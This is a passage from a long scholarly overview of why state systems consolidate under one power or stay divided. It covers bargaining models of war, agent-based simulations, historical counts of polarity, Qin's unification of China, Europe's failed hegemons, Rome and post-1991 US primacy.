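Levine and Modica's result holds only when outsiders have little influence. A strong power beyond the hegemon's reach can support rebels until they can survive alone, so one upset might end the hegemony. Dehio gave powers at the edge of the European system a similar role. In a simple version of their model, Levine and Modica also found that the hegemonies that emerge have inefficiently high taxes, well-paid officials and low welfare, because conflict favours powerful states over those that serve their people well.

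The model is better at predicting where a system will end up than when it will get there. If upsets are rare enough, a divided system could be temporary in the model and still last longer than any period of practical interest.

### Promises that a stronger rival will not keep

None of this explains why states would fight if they could agree on the likely result and avoid the damage. Lake and Wan (2025) write in *Paradigm Shift* that, over the past three decades, scholars have come to see war as a failure of bargaining that leaves everyone worse off than some agreement they could have reached without fighting. James Fearon set out the main reasons bargaining fails in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). One is that states hide information about their strength and resolve. Another, the *commitment problem*, arises when a state would like to make a promise but everyone knows that it will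 later have reason to break it.

Suppose two equally strong states, A and B, share an income of 100 a year for five years. The winner of a war would take all the remaining income, and war would cost each side 10. Fighting now is worth half of 500, minus 10, or 240, to each. A promise to share the income equally is worth 250 to each, so both should prefer peace.

But suppose that B is rising fast, and that from next year A would have only a 20% chance of winning. With four years of income left, war would then be worth 70 to A (20% of 400, minus 10), so B would have no reason to give A more than 70 over those years. Even if B hands over all of this year's 100, A can expect at most 170 if it waits. It can expect 240 if it fights now, so it attacks. Both states would still have been better off with equal shares, and B would gladly promise them, but nobody could make B keep that promise once it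 was stronger.

If B rose more slowly, a deal would be possible. Suppose that A's chance of winning fell by 7.5 percentage points a year, to 42.5% next year. A would then be able to get up to 260 by waiting: 100 this year, plus 42.5% of 400, minus 10. It would accept a gradual decline. Under these rules, A attacks if

*yearly fall in A's chance of winning × years remaining after this one > A's current chance of losing*.

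The left side is what A loses by letting its position weaken, and the right side is the most B can offer in compensation this year. In the fast case the figures are 1.2 and 0.5, so A attacks. In the slow case they are 0.3 and 0.5, so A waits. The political scientist Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that several apparently different explanations of war share this structure, in which power shifts too quickly for the rising side to compensate the declining one.

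Caring about the distant future does not guarantee peace. If A and B had 20 years of income at stake, the left side of the formula would be 1.4 for the slow shift, and A would attack. Each percentage point of power would affect more years of income, but B could still offer only one year's income before the shift begins.

Krainin and Wiseman (2016), in *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems*, found a similar effect with any number of countries. In their model, military strength changes partly at random and partly according to how much each country consumes, and no country hides information. If the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and soon spreads through the whole network, which would leave few survivors if wars eliminate their losers. The one-time losses from fighting matter little to a country that expects to benefit for a very long time from removing a rival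 that might one day overtake it.

Changes in power make the difference. Krainin's *Multilateral War Bargaining* models three players with fixed strength and full information, and in that model war never happens. The threat of war only shapes the alliances. A strong ally makes it easier to threaten the player left out but demands a larger share of the gains, so a player may balance or bandwagon depending on which effect matters more.

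Krainin and Wiseman find that countries with limited patience can sustain peace more easily if they are equally strong or if something preserves any inequality between them. A large but fixed gap may therefore be safer than a small one that might widen. They also find that changing the number of countries has no consistent effect, which is a reason not to give much weight to Wagner's preference for three or to the sizes 1, 3, 7 and 15. Those numbers come from models in which strength changes only through conquest or expulsion.

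Concessions can create their own commitment problem when what a state gives up is also a source of strength, such as a province with a fortress or a mine. If small gains greatly improve the receiver's chances in war, the receiver can use each concession to demand another, and the weaker state may gradually disappear. If the odds are less sensitive to such gains, the concessions eventually stop at a division that both sides accept. A system can therefore consolidate without a war, and the state that gave up 10 of its 25 units for safety was taking this risk.

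### Simulated worlds

Equations become hard to solve once dozens of states fight, ally and grow at the same time, so some researchers run simulations instead. Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka built an early one, described in *Machiavelli in Machina* (1977), with 98 states on a map of hexagons. States judged their neighbours' strength imperfectly, looked for allies and took territory when they won. Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll expanded this approach in *Exploring Realpolitik* (1990) and compared rulers who seized whatever they could with others who tried to preserve a balance. In both projects, some simulations ended with one state and others with several.

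The political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman designed the best-known later version, the Emergent Polarity Model, for his book *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (1997). *Meta-Analysis of Social Models* (Köhler-Bußmeier and Störmer, 2019) describes its rules. The world is a ten-by-ten grid, and each square starts as a separate state with about 50 units of resources. Some states are "predators" and others are "prey". Prey treat each neighbour as it treated them in the last round, while predators may attack without provocation when they have more than three times their target's resources. War drains both sides, and the side with more resources takes the square. A state that loses its capital collapses, and any territory that a conquest cuts off from the rest of its state becomes independent.

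In this model, states that feel threatened by the same predator automatically form an alliance, and the predator compares its own resources with their combined total. For example, a predator with 90 units would attack a neighbour with 25, but not two allied neighbours with 25 each. If it reaches 160 units by taking territory elsewhere, it is more than three times as strong as the pair and can attack them too. Balancing works as long as the alliance grows at least as fast as the predator.

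Cederman's early experiments, published in 1994, led him to the unexpected conclusion that alliances and an advantage for defenders may make a single empire more likely. These two conditions stop most predator states from starting to expand, so one that does break through may face only small neighbours, none large enough to stop it. The effect depends on the threshold for attack, since a lower one would let several large states emerge together.

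Results of this kind may reflect arbitrary settings such as the three-to-one rule, and Cederman regarded sensitivity to such settings as the most serious threat to this kind of research. To test for it, Störmer rewrote Cederman's program from a printed copy of the original code, and the two researchers varied its settings widely, including the threshold for attack, the share of predators, the cost of battle, yearly income and the rate at which states tax their provinces. When the number of states changed much, it tended to fall, but in most configurations it did not fall significantly.

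The second finding counts against treating consolidation as the normal result of anarchy. It doesn't show that real systems usually stay divided, because the proportion depends on which settings Köhler-Bußmeier and Störmer sampled, and a world where predators are rare or battles are ruinous will change little. They left open which combinations of settings lead to consolidation and whether those combinations resemble anything in history.

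A more recent simulation by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama, Lin and Sng uses real geography instead of a uniform board. In it, the same conditions can lead to different outcomes, some more likely than others, and terrain is the main influence on whether one state takes over.

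## How often have state systems ended under one power?

Historical records, unlike simulations, give a rough idea of how often real systems consolidate. Since the late 1990s, several groups of scholars have used them to study how often one state came to dominate a system and whether the others tried to stop it.

Most earlier tests used evidence from Europe after about 1500. As Kaufman and colleagues point out, scholars had developed the theory to explain that same system, so European evidence could count against it but could not show that it applied elsewhere. Waltz had made a much broader claim in 1993, that hegemony leads to balance and has done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate".

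### Eight studies of older systems

*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) tests Waltz's claim with eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years, two of them on the rise of Rome. *The Balance of Power in World History*, published the same year, presents the studies at greater length.

| System | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 900–600 BC | Assyria dominated most of the region, then fell to the Babylonians and Medes |
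| Greek cities and Persia | 5th century BC | An alliance of Greek cities defeated a Persian invasion, and Greece stayed divided |
| Mediterranean (two studies) | Centred on the Roman Republic | Rome conquered or subordinated all the other great powers |
| India | 600–232 BC | One kingdom, Magadha, grew into an empire covering most of the subcontinent |
| China | Up to 221 BC | Qin conquered all its rivals |
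| The Americas | AD 1400–1800 | The Aztecs and Incas built empires, and Spain conquered both |
| East Asia | AD 1300–1900 | China was usually far stronger than its neighbours but left most of them to govern themselves |

Hegemony was the result in case after case, which would have been enough to reject Waltz's theory on outcomes alone. The study also tested whether states had tried to balance and failed, in which case Waltz would have been right about behaviour and wrong only about its results. It counted an alliance as balancing only if its members meant to check a state that might dominate the whole system. It also covered internal balancing, including emulation, which should have become more common as the danger of hegemony grew.

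The findings don't fit any theory that predicts a general tendency toward balance. The authors attributed much of the difference between systems to conditions that balance-of-power theory leaves out, such as how well a conqueror could govern the territory it took.

One of the Roman studies covers a crisis in about 201 BC, when states resisting one strong power helped a stronger one. Philip V of Macedon was expanding around the Aegean, and Rhodes, Pergamum and other threatened states asked Rome for help. Rome defeated Philip in 197 BC, and about fifty years later it controlled Greece. Kaufman and colleagues note that distance makes this mistake easier, because a strong but faraway power can look less threatening than a slightly weaker neighbour.

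The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni disputed the study in a 2009 comment in the same journal, and the authors replied in *A Comedy of Errors?* The verdict on the theory depends heavily on how long a hegemony must last to count against it. Waltz could say that Assyria's fall restored a balance, as he would expect. But Persia took over most of the same region within about 75 years, and Rome dominated the Mediterranean for centuries.

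Nexon rejected the idea that balance is the normal condition. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), on the blog Duck of Minerva, he allowed that a weaker version of the theory might survive, but only if it separated the behaviour Waltz described from Waltz's predictions about how systems end up.

The eight studies are not fully independent, because they cover only four regions that developed more or less separately. Half come from one connected region, where Persia inherited much of the territory Assyria had controlled, the Greek cities fought Persia, and Rome later absorbed the Greek cities. Two more concern East Asia. The choice of cases may also exaggerate how often one state wins, because empires leave more records and attract more historians than failed conquests do. Partly for this reason, the book compares its cases with a larger database covering most of known international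 history.

### Counting the centuries

Wilkinson avoided picking famous episodes by recording the state of a system at fixed intervals. For East Asia, he applied his seven-step scale every 25 years from 1025 BC to AD 1850, which gave 116 dates. In *The Power Configuration Sequence of the Central World System, 1500–700 BC* (2004), he did the same for the Near East every ten years, which gave 81 dates. The two series give these totals.

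| Configuration | East Asia, 1025 BC–AD 1850 | Near East, 1500–700 BC |
|---|---|---|
| Universal empire | 12 (10%) | 0 |
| Hegemonic | 11 (9%) | 3 (4%) |
| Unipolar, without hegemony | 34 (29%) | 21 (26%) |
| Bipolar | 14 (12%) | 6 (7%) |
| Tripolar | 11 (9%) | 15 (19%) |
| Multipolar (four or more) | 32 (28%) | 36 (44%) |
| Nonpolar | 2 (2%) | 0 |

East Asia had one great power on 57 of the dates and two or more on another 57. The Near East had one on 24 dates and two or more on 57, or about 70%. *Analysis of Power-Structure Fluctuations in the “Longue Durée”*, which examines a similar series from about 500 BC to AD 1800, reports that the Indian system had an unusual tendency to have either one or two great powers.

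None of this supports the idea that every system has the same normal condition. Wilkinson distinguishes a strong claim, that systems are multipolar most of the time, from a weak one, that multipolarity is the most common configuration. Only the weak claim holds for the Near East. Neither holds for East Asia, but the weak claim falls short there by only two dates, and it would hold if Wilkinson had counted systems with three great powers as multipolar.

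The totals also don't show the long periods in which little changed. Wilkinson concluded that East Asia had gone through several "stability epochs". The Zhou dynasty was the hegemon on the first eight dates, from 1025 to 850 BC. On every date from 725 to 300 BC, the system had at least two great powers. It was multipolar on nine dates in a row from AD 1025 to 1225. From 1275 onward, it had a single great power on 21 of 24 dates, first the Mongols, then the Ming and then the Manchus.

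Consolidation was usually reversible. In the East Asian series, a single great power gave way to several or to none 13 times between one date and the next, and several gave way to one 13 times. In both cases the chance within 25 years was about 23%. Levine and Modica's model predicts that a hegemony will far outlast a divided system if outsiders have little influence. The series as a whole shows no such difference, though the period after 1275 looks closer to the model's prediction.

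Complete control was especially hard to keep. Of the 12 dates that Wilkinson coded as universal empire, only four were followed by universal empire at the next date. When a universal empire ended, there was usually still only one great power at the next date, though the rest of the system had gained some freedom.

These figures depend a good deal on judgement. Qin's unification of China, the most famous case, does not appear in the series as a universal empire because Wilkinson coded the system for 225 and 200 BC, and the dynasty ruled between those dates, from 221 to 206 BC. He coded 1800 as a universal empire partly because Burma, Siam and North Vietnam deferred to the Manchus. His own notes for that year describe Siam as stable and strong and Burma as independent, so another historian might have chosen hegemony or unipolarity.

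The boundary of the system matters as much. Wilkinson includes whichever states regularly fought and negotiated with one another, which in East Asia eventually meant Korea, Mongolia, Tibet and much of Southeast Asia as well as China. For 1575 he counts two great powers, Ming China and Burma, because Burma had recently conquered Siam and several smaller states. If he had drawn the boundary around China alone, he would have classified the Ming as a universal empire. The choice of boundary can therefore favor the result a scholar expects, since hegemony is easier to find in smaller systems and balance in larger ones.

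### What brought back several powers?

Even where several powers coexisted for long periods, balancing may not have been the reason. Wilkinson checked this for the Near East by looking at what other states did each time one power rose above the rest, and what happened each time it lost that lead.

The system went from multipolarity to a single dominant power seven times. States mostly joined the leader in two of these cases, both involving Egypt. In four others, the threatened states resisted separately and lost. A coalition formed in time only once, against Sargon II of Assyria after 720 BC, and he defeated it. Six periods of dominance ended because the leading state turned to domestic affairs or suffered rebellion or civil war. No coalition was the main cause of any of these endings.

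Resistance could still matter without an alliance. Tuthmosis III of Egypt defeated a coalition at Megiddo in the 1450s BC but could not secure Syria, because individual states there kept fighting him. Wilkinson credits this local resistance, rather than the coalition, with keeping the system multipolar for the rest of that decade. The difficulty of holding territory limited Egypt's power, much as Gilpin's theory would suggest.

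The evidence is poor in places. Much of it comes from kings who boasted about their victories, so coalitions that deterred an attack may have left no trace. Ancient Egypt has at least nine competing chronologies, and the choice among them can change which kings count as contemporaries. Wilkinson also had to decide what counted as resisting alone. He describes the opposition to Assyria's rise in the 740s BC as isolated, although in his narrative Urartu and the Syrian kingdom of Arpad fought Assyria as allies in 743.

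Coalitions formed sooner toward the end of the period. Wilkinson suggests that a believer in deliberate balancing might see this as the start of very slow learning. If so, balance-of-power theory could fit later systems better than early ones, and Europe is the obvious case to check.

### Land powers and sea powers

Europe is still the best evidence that balancing works. Levy and Thompson (2005) examined its great powers from 1495 to 1999, separating periods when the leading land power was close to dominating the continent from periods when it was merely the strongest. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson 2007) summarises the result, which is that the other great powers consistently balanced against near-hegemons but not against weaker leaders. This fits the view that states put up with inequality until their independence is in danger.

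There have been only a few serious attempts to dominate Europe in the past five centuries. The usual list is the Habsburgs in the sixteenth century, Louis XIV, Napoleon, and Germany in the two world wars. All five failed, which makes it unlikely that such attempts usually succeed, but five cases are too few to show that balancing is close to certain to stop them. If each attempt had had a one in five chance of succeeding, all five would still have failed about a third of the time. Recording alliances every year or every five years does not solve the problem of having so few cases, because most of the entries belong to the same few struggles.

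Levy (2022), in *Research Summary*, calls it a puzzle that balancing prevented hegemony in Europe while hegemonies formed in other self-contained continental systems, including ancient China's. Levy and Thompson thought Europe's balancing depended on a distinctive set of arrangements that other systems probably lacked.

*Balancing on Land and at Sea* found the reverse pattern at sea over the same five centuries. Great powers allied against the leading naval power much less often than they allied against leading land powers in Europe. When sea power was more concentrated, the coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller. Great powers made more alliances with the leading sea power than against it, and those alliances were larger.

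A large navy can blockade a coast and seize colonies, but it cannot by itself occupy another great power's capital. Britain's army was usually small by continental standards, so France and Russia could threaten their neighbours more than Britain could. Britain could also offer money and ships to any state fighting the leading land power. States that allied with Britain against Napoleon were therefore balancing against the leading land power while siding with the leading naval power.

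Concentrated naval power may also be normal for economic reasons. *Sea Power* presents a formal model in which high fixed costs and expensive equipment make power more concentrated at sea than on land and produce cycles and periodic arms races. Data on more than two dozen navies in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries support the model. If these costs usually result in a single dominant navy, other states can infer little from its existence about whether its owner intends to conquer them.

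The political scientist David Blagden challenged Levy and Thompson's argument in 2011, and they defended it in the same journal. Any study of alliances misses internal balancing, such as the large naval programme that Germany began in 1898 with Britain as its main target. Some coalitions also formed at sea. France, Spain and the Dutch Republic all fought Britain during the American War of Independence, when Britain had no major European ally. The leading sea power faced some resistance, though less than a leading land power would have.

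### The United States after 1991

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States led its rivals by more than any state in the modern European system had. Waltz expected new great powers to restore a balance, but William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that American primacy could last for decades. A potential challenger such as China or Russia had strong neighbours, which would react to its growing power before it could match the United States. The United States had no great power on its borders, so it could wait for those neighbours to react.

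Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth went further in *World Out of Balance* (2008), arguing that balancing becomes less likely once the leader's advantage passes a certain point, because no feasible coalition could match the leader and each potential member would risk punishment for trying. Levy and Thompson found that in Europe, balancing became more likely as the leader approached hegemony. Both can be true if states resist most when a leader is powerful enough to frighten them but still weak enough to beat.

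The American case can't establish that upper limit on its own. The United States was far ahead of the other great powers, but it was also the leading sea power and an ocean away from them. Its lack of opponents could be due to the size of its lead, its location, or its limited interest in conquering other great powers. Only one modern state has been in this position, so historians can't separate these factors by comparing cases.

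Robert Pape and T. V. Paul argued that states were trying to restrain the United States by milder means than a military alliance, which they called *soft balancing*. French leaders said openly that they wanted a world with several poles, and France, Germany and Russia opposed the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander replied that this behaviour was ordinary diplomatic friction. Kaufman and colleagues report the dispute and warn against stretching a term to fit whatever states do. Lieber and Alexander's objection is strong, because opposition in the United Nations does not give anyone the means to defeat or contain the leading power.

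Meanwhile many states kept or sought American protection. NATO, the alliance that the United States leads in Europe and North America, grew from 16 members in 1991 to 32 in 2024. American spending averaged 68% of the alliance's defence spending between 1960 and 2024, according to the Cato Institute (2025), a think tank that wants the United States to reduce its commitments abroad. That figure includes American forces meant for other regions, so it overstates what the United States spent on defending Europe. Even so, its allies had little reason to resist a leader that paid for much of their security.

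Scholars disagree about whether unipolarity has ended. Brooks and Wohlforth argued in *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023) that the American lead had shrunk but that no other state yet equaled the United States. Jennifer Lind concluded in *Back to Bipolarity* (2024) that China had become a superpower and that the world had two poles again. They disagree partly about what counts as a pole. China may fall short if a pole must roughly match the leader in every important kind of power, but it clearly qualifies if a pole only has to be a state that no other can ignore or easily defeat. Under the second definition, Russia's nuclear arsenal gives it a claim as well.

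It is also unclear how much of the change is due to balancing. China has built up its armed forces with the United States in mind, but the economic growth that paid for them began in the late 1970s, when the two countries were cooperating against the Soviet Union. Defense Priorities (2024), another think tank that favours a smaller American military role, argues that the pursuit of primacy unites adversaries who want to counterbalance the United States. Russia and North Korea signed a mutual defence treaty in 2024. China and Russia, the two strongest of these states, have cooperated more closely since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but they have not promised to fight for each other.

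## Why did ancient China unify while Europe stayed divided?

The state of Qin conquered the last of its rivals in 221 BC and made China an empire. No state has conquered all the great powers of modern Europe, although in both systems independent states fought constantly, exchanged envoys and formed alliances against dangerous neighbours. Hui compares China from 656 to 221 BC with Europe from 1495 to 1815 to find out why the outcomes differed. She starts each period with the first war that drew in most of the major states. In China this was a war against the southern state of Chu, and in Europe it followed the French invasion of Italy.

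### Three centuries of balance

Until the middle of the fourth century BC, China's states balanced against one another much as Waltz would expect. Qi led the alliance that checked Chu in 656 BC, and Jin checked Chu again in 632. The Jin and Chu camps then fought for most of a century, but neither could subdue the other, and they made peace in 546. Wu, a rising power in the south-east, captured Chu's capital in 506, but Qin helped Chu recover, and Wu fell to its neighbour Yue in 473. Jin broke up into Han, Wei and Zhao in 453.

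The number of states still fell. Chinese chronicles name more than a hundred for the early part of the period, but only seven large ones remained by about 250 BC. Lü Buwei, a chancellor of Qin, already wondered why tens of thousands of states had dwindled to 3,000 and then to a handful (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, 2023), although his early figures are legendary.

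According to *State Transformation in Early China* (Brooks, 2017), many small states vanished in the first centuries, but all the major ones survived. Their armies were made up of hereditary chariot warriors who each lived off a landholding, and this limited how far a state could expand. States later made these warriors the officers of a new kind of army. The great powers themselves eliminated many of the smaller states. Hui's *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005) lists Han's conquest of Zheng, Zhao's of Zhongshan, Qi's of Song and Chu's of Lu.

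Balancing still worked against Wei and Qi when each was the strongest state. When Wei besieged the capital of Zhao in 354 BC, Qi attacked Wei's own territory, forced its army to hurry home and defeated it. Qi rescued Han from Wei in a similar way in 341. Qi then became the strongest state, until an alliance devastated it in 284. *Balancing in Ancient China*, by Qi Haixia, contrasts these successes with the failure to stop Qin. The contrast is useful because the terrain and most of the states were the same. But the alliance of 284 also helped Qin by ruining the only state that could still match it.

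### How Qin won

Qin was one of the weaker great powers in 356 BC, when its minister Shang Yang began to reorganise it. He borrowed from earlier reforms, especially Wei's, but applied them more thoroughly. Officials chosen on merit replaced the nobility and governed through prefectures, counties, townships and villages, which let the court reach individual households. The state gave land to every registered man, taxed away almost everything he produced above subsistence, and conscripted him. Soldiers earned land, honours and servants for victories, and faced torture or death for desertion.

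Hui counted wars involving at least one great power. From 656 to 357 BC, Qin started 11 of 161 such wars (7%). From 356 to 221 BC, it started 51 of 95 (54%) and won 47 of those 51.

Qin lay in the far west, so its armies had to travel far. It took nearby land first and used it as a base for the next campaign. In Boulding's terms, this moved Qin's home base forward, so its armies lost less strength on the way to each new target.

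Qin's rivals formed only eight alliances in response to the 51 wars. Qin defeated or broke up five of them, and the other three defeated Qin but did no lasting damage. The six rivals used much of their strength against one another, fighting among themselves in 27 of the 95 wars. Zhao created a strong cavalry in 307 BC but used it to seize land from weaker neighbours. In 279 BC, Qin asked Zhao for peace so that it could invade Chu without fear of attack from behind, and Zhao agreed.

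Qin also used bribery and deception to divide its enemies. In 312 BC it faced an alliance of Qi and Chu, each of which was stronger than Qin. Its king offered Chu's king 600 *li* of territory (about 300 kilometres) to abandon Qi, then handed over only six. Chu attacked in anger, Qi stayed out of the war, and Chu lost badly. Qin later bribed officials in Zhao to have an able commander dismissed, and crushed Zhao in 260 BC. Qin killed so many enemy soldiers that the defeated states could not easily rebuild their armies.

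By 257 BC Qin held about half of the territory in the system, and the other six states together could no longer match it. In Niou and Ordeshook's basic model, Qin's victory would then have been certain, but the actual outcome remained uncertain a little longer. In 247 an alliance under a single general from Wei drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin then bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

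From 236 BC Qin attacked quickly to give its rivals no time to form another alliance. It conquered Han in 230, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221. The reforms that had strengthened these states against attack had also given them all fairly orderly administrations. Qin could convert these into prefectures and counties, which made the defeated states easier to absorb.

Hui attributes Qin's success mostly to its own reforms, but Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues point out that its rivals had reformed too. *State Formation and Bureaucratization*, a study of wars and administrators in China before 221 BC, counts the counties that each state controlled directly and finds that centralisation was very uneven. This fits Hui's account but does not settle the matter. A state could also gain counties by conquering land, so some of Qin's administrative lead may have resulted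 from its victories.

### Why Europe's conquerors fell short

France and the Habsburg empire, the first states to seek dominance in modern Europe, relied on mercenaries, loans and the sale of public offices instead of building administrations like Qin's. These methods made later wars harder to pay for. Lenders who doubted a king would repay them took over his future taxes, sometimes for years, and officials who had bought their posts pocketed much of the revenue. Unpaid troops mutinied, as Spain's did when they sacked Antwerp in 1576.

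France might have taken another course. In 1445 Charles VII created Europe's first standing army, a force of heavy cavalry, and raised taxes sharply. But he still hired mercenaries as infantry and sold offices, and his successors relied on these easier methods when they invaded Italy. They could not easily stop, because they would have had to repay loans and compensate the office-holders. Other states copied France and took on the same weaknesses. Hui calls the result a "balance of relative weaknesses". Wars often ended with borders close to where they had started.

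From the mid-seventeenth century, Prussia and Russia built stronger administrations and began to expand. Revolutionary France went much further, with direct rule, universal conscription, national taxation and promotion by merit. Napoleon then came closer to ruling Europe than anyone before him.

Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812 with about 600,000 troops, half of them supplied by his allies. The king of Qin sent an army of the same reported size against Chu in the 220s BC and raised it entirely from his own population. Yet France alone had about 25 million people, probably more than all the Warring States together. Qin had crippled the states it defeated, but Napoleon could not do the same because he needed allies. Prussia rebuilt its army partly along French lines and, like Austria, later turned on him. Disbanded Spanish soldiers fought a guerrilla war against his occupation.

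Hui adds that the Revolution alarmed the rest of Europe at once, whereas Qi's strength had distracted other states from Qin's rise. European states also had weaker administrations than Qin's victims, which made them harder to absorb. Britain could borrow cheaply from its own public and pay other states to fight. These explanations are all plausible, but we can't tell from one failed conqueror which mattered most. Some of Hui's evidence on European states comes from Thomas Ertman's *Birth of the Leviathan* (1997). *Darwin and War in Ancient China, Sengoku Japan, and Early Modern Europe*, a post on the blog The Scholar's Stage, notes that scholars now dispute Ertman's conclusions.

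### Mountains, plains and good soil

Geography is the main rival explanation. Jared Diamond argued in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that mountains, forests and an indented coastline kept Europe divided, while China had fewer barriers. Hui replies that large rivers and mountain ranges also divided the Warring States. China is more mountainous than Europe, with more than 33% of its traditional farming regions above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6% of Europe. But Hui's reply overlooks the sea. None of Qin's enemies had a barrier like the English Channel, which protected Britain while it paid for much of the fighting against Napoleon.

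Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues think that the position of the barriers matters more than their number. They divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 kilometres, or about a day's walk. Every hexagon starts as a separate state in 1000 BC, and the simulation runs to AD 1500 in steps of five years. Fertile places see more border wars. The winner of a war takes one hexagon, and hexagons on a state's border sometimes break away. State A's chance of winning a war against state B is

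*A's resources ÷ (A's resources + B's resources) × 1 ÷ (1 + obstacles)*.

The obstacles are rough terrain and extreme heat or cold. Their combined value is close to 0 on a temperate plain and 2 in very rugged country. Suppose A has 60 units of resources and B has 40. On the plain, A wins 60% of their wars and B wins 40%. In the rugged country, A wins 20%, B wins 13%, and the border doesn't move in the other 67%.

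The researchers ran the simulation 30 times and measured unity by summing the squares of each state's share of territory. One state holding all the territory scores 1, and four equal states score 0.25. China's average passed 0.5 after about 300 steps, or around AD 500, and approached 1 by the end, when Europe's was still about 0.2. The researchers then removed the barriers to conquest, the differences in soil, or both.

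| Barriers to conquest | Quality of land | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As in reality | As in reality | China unifies and Europe stays divided |
| As in reality | The same everywhere | Almost no change |
| None | As in reality | China unifies first and Europe a few centuries later |
| None | The same everywhere | Both unify at a similar pace |

Either natural barriers or the distribution of fertile land is enough on its own to make China unify sooner than Europe. China has a large, fertile plain in the north with other productive plains close by, so a state that unites the north can usually overpower the rest. Europe's good land is more scattered, and seas and mountains separate Britain, Spain, Italy and Scandinavia from the plain that runs from France to Poland.

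The simulation explains why China kept reuniting better than it explains why Qin won. One variant starts in AD 250, when Rome still had its empire and China had split into three. China reunited, while Europe grew more divided and the Roman Empire never returned after it collapsed. Hui credits China's later reunifications partly to the bureaucracy that Qin left behind, but the simulation produces them without that bureaucracy.

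Qin itself fits the model less well. In the basic version, every unification of China begins on one of three neighbouring plains, none of which is Qin's homeland. The Qin region becomes a starting point only when the researchers add the effects of the steppe and of the easily worked soil of the north-west. The simulated states also cannot form alliances. The researchers expect alliances would strengthen their result, because Europe had several centres from which to resist a leader and China did not. They have not tested this, and in Cederman's early experiments alliances sometimes made a single empire more likely.

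The results for other continents are another reason for caution. The basic version produces large states across sub-Saharan Africa and empires in Argentina and the eastern United States, where none existed before 1500. The researchers got more realistic maps after they allowed for tropical disease, the slow spread of maize and the use of seabird droppings as fertiliser in Peru. These corrections are sensible, but the researchers made them after seeing the errors.

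### A threat from one side

In *Unified China and Divided Europe*, Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) argue that a severe threat from outside on one side favours an empire, while smaller outside threats from two sides favour several states. Before 1800, every major invasion of China came from the north, mostly by nomads from the Eurasian steppe. Europe faced weaker attacks from several directions.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose a land 1,000 kilometres across can raise 1,600 in taxes, and an army costs the square of its strength. An army also loses 25 points of strength when it fights 500 kilometres from its capital. Nomads with a strength of 30 threaten one end of the land. An empire can avoid the loss by putting its capital at that end, where an army strong enough to stop the nomads costs 900. If two states split the land and the taxes equally, the one on the frontier has only 800 and goes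 bankrupt paying for the same army.

Now suppose that raiders with a strength of 20 threaten both ends. An empire with its capital in the middle needs an army with a strength of 45, which costs 2,025, more than it can afford. Two states with capitals at opposite ends need to spend only 400 each. The empire could save money by keeping an army at each end, but Ko and colleagues assume that an army as strong as the ruler's own would break away.

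They tested the Chinese half of the argument with records from 220 BC to AD 1839. Each additional nomad attack in a decade was associated with a rise of 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points in the long-run probability that China was united. The immediate effect was slightly negative, possibly because an invasion first breaks up the existing state. The estimates cover only one country, and the records start too late to explain Qin's victory. Qin, Zhao and Yan all bordered the steppe and built walls against the nomads, yet only Qin conquered the other states.

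Europe's records are too sparse for the same test. Charlemagne's Frankish empire did break up while Vikings, Magyars and Muslim forces attacked it from different sides. The attacks eased after about 1100, but the number of European states kept rising. Ko and colleagues suggest that by then the earlier division had allowed independent cities and a powerful Catholic Church to develop, and that both made it harder for an emperor to unite the continent.

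This evidence complicates Levine and Modica's prediction that strong outsiders weaken hegemony, because nomads who attack across a single frontier can give everyone behind it a reason to accept one ruler.

### Why Rome succeeded only once

Rome unified the Mediterranean without anything like Qin's bureaucracy. The historian William Harris argued in 1979 that Rome was unusually warlike. Arthur Eckstein replied in *Mediterranean Anarchy, Interstate War, and the Rise of Rome* (2006) that Rome's rivals were warlike too, and that Rome stood out for its skill in absorbing outsiders. It gave the Italian communities it defeated treaties or citizenship, and mostly asked them for soldiers.

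These allies supplied about half of Rome's army or more. Hannibal killed perhaps 50,000 of its soldiers at Cannae in 216 BC, and some allies deserted, but most stayed loyal and Rome soon had more men under arms than before. Hui regards dependence on allies as a weakness in European conquerors, and it was one for Napoleon. Rome's allies had more to lose by leaving than Napoleon's did, because they shared in the land and plunder from Rome's victories. Qin and Rome governed very differently, but both could use conquered people to conquer others.

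Rome also fought its main rivals one at a time. When Egypt grew weak under a child king, Philip V of Macedon and Antiochus III, who ruled much of the Near East, reportedly agreed to divide Egypt's overseas possessions. In the crisis that followed, Rhodes and Pergamum asked Rome for help. Greek states helped Rome defeat Philip, and about seven years later Philip helped Rome defeat Antiochus.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues tried to reproduce Rome's success in a simulation. A better climate around the Mediterranean was not enough, and neither was a military advantage for Rome. With both, larger Mediterranean empires appeared, but they seldom extended beyond the Alps. Rome may therefore have needed several unlikely advantages at once.

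Walter Scheidel asked in *Escape from Rome* (2019) why no later power repeated Rome's success in Europe. He attributed much of the failure to taxation. The Germanic kings who replaced the western emperors gradually lost the Roman tax system and rewarded their followers with land. Those followers became nobles with their own soldiers and income, and kings could no longer pay for large armies over long periods. By the time rulers could tax heavily again, Europe had several states of similar strength. Scheidel also thought Europe's terrain and its distance from the steppe made a new empire less likely.

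Charles V, the Habsburg emperor of the early sixteenth century, held a great deal of territory but failed to unify Europe. He inherited most of his lands, ruled them as separate kingdoms, and fought France, the Ottomans and German Protestant princes. When he gave up power in the 1550s, he divided his lands between his son and his brother. His failure fits Hui's explanation, which is weak administration, but it also fits explanations based on terrain and on enemies on several fronts.

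### Which conditions mattered?

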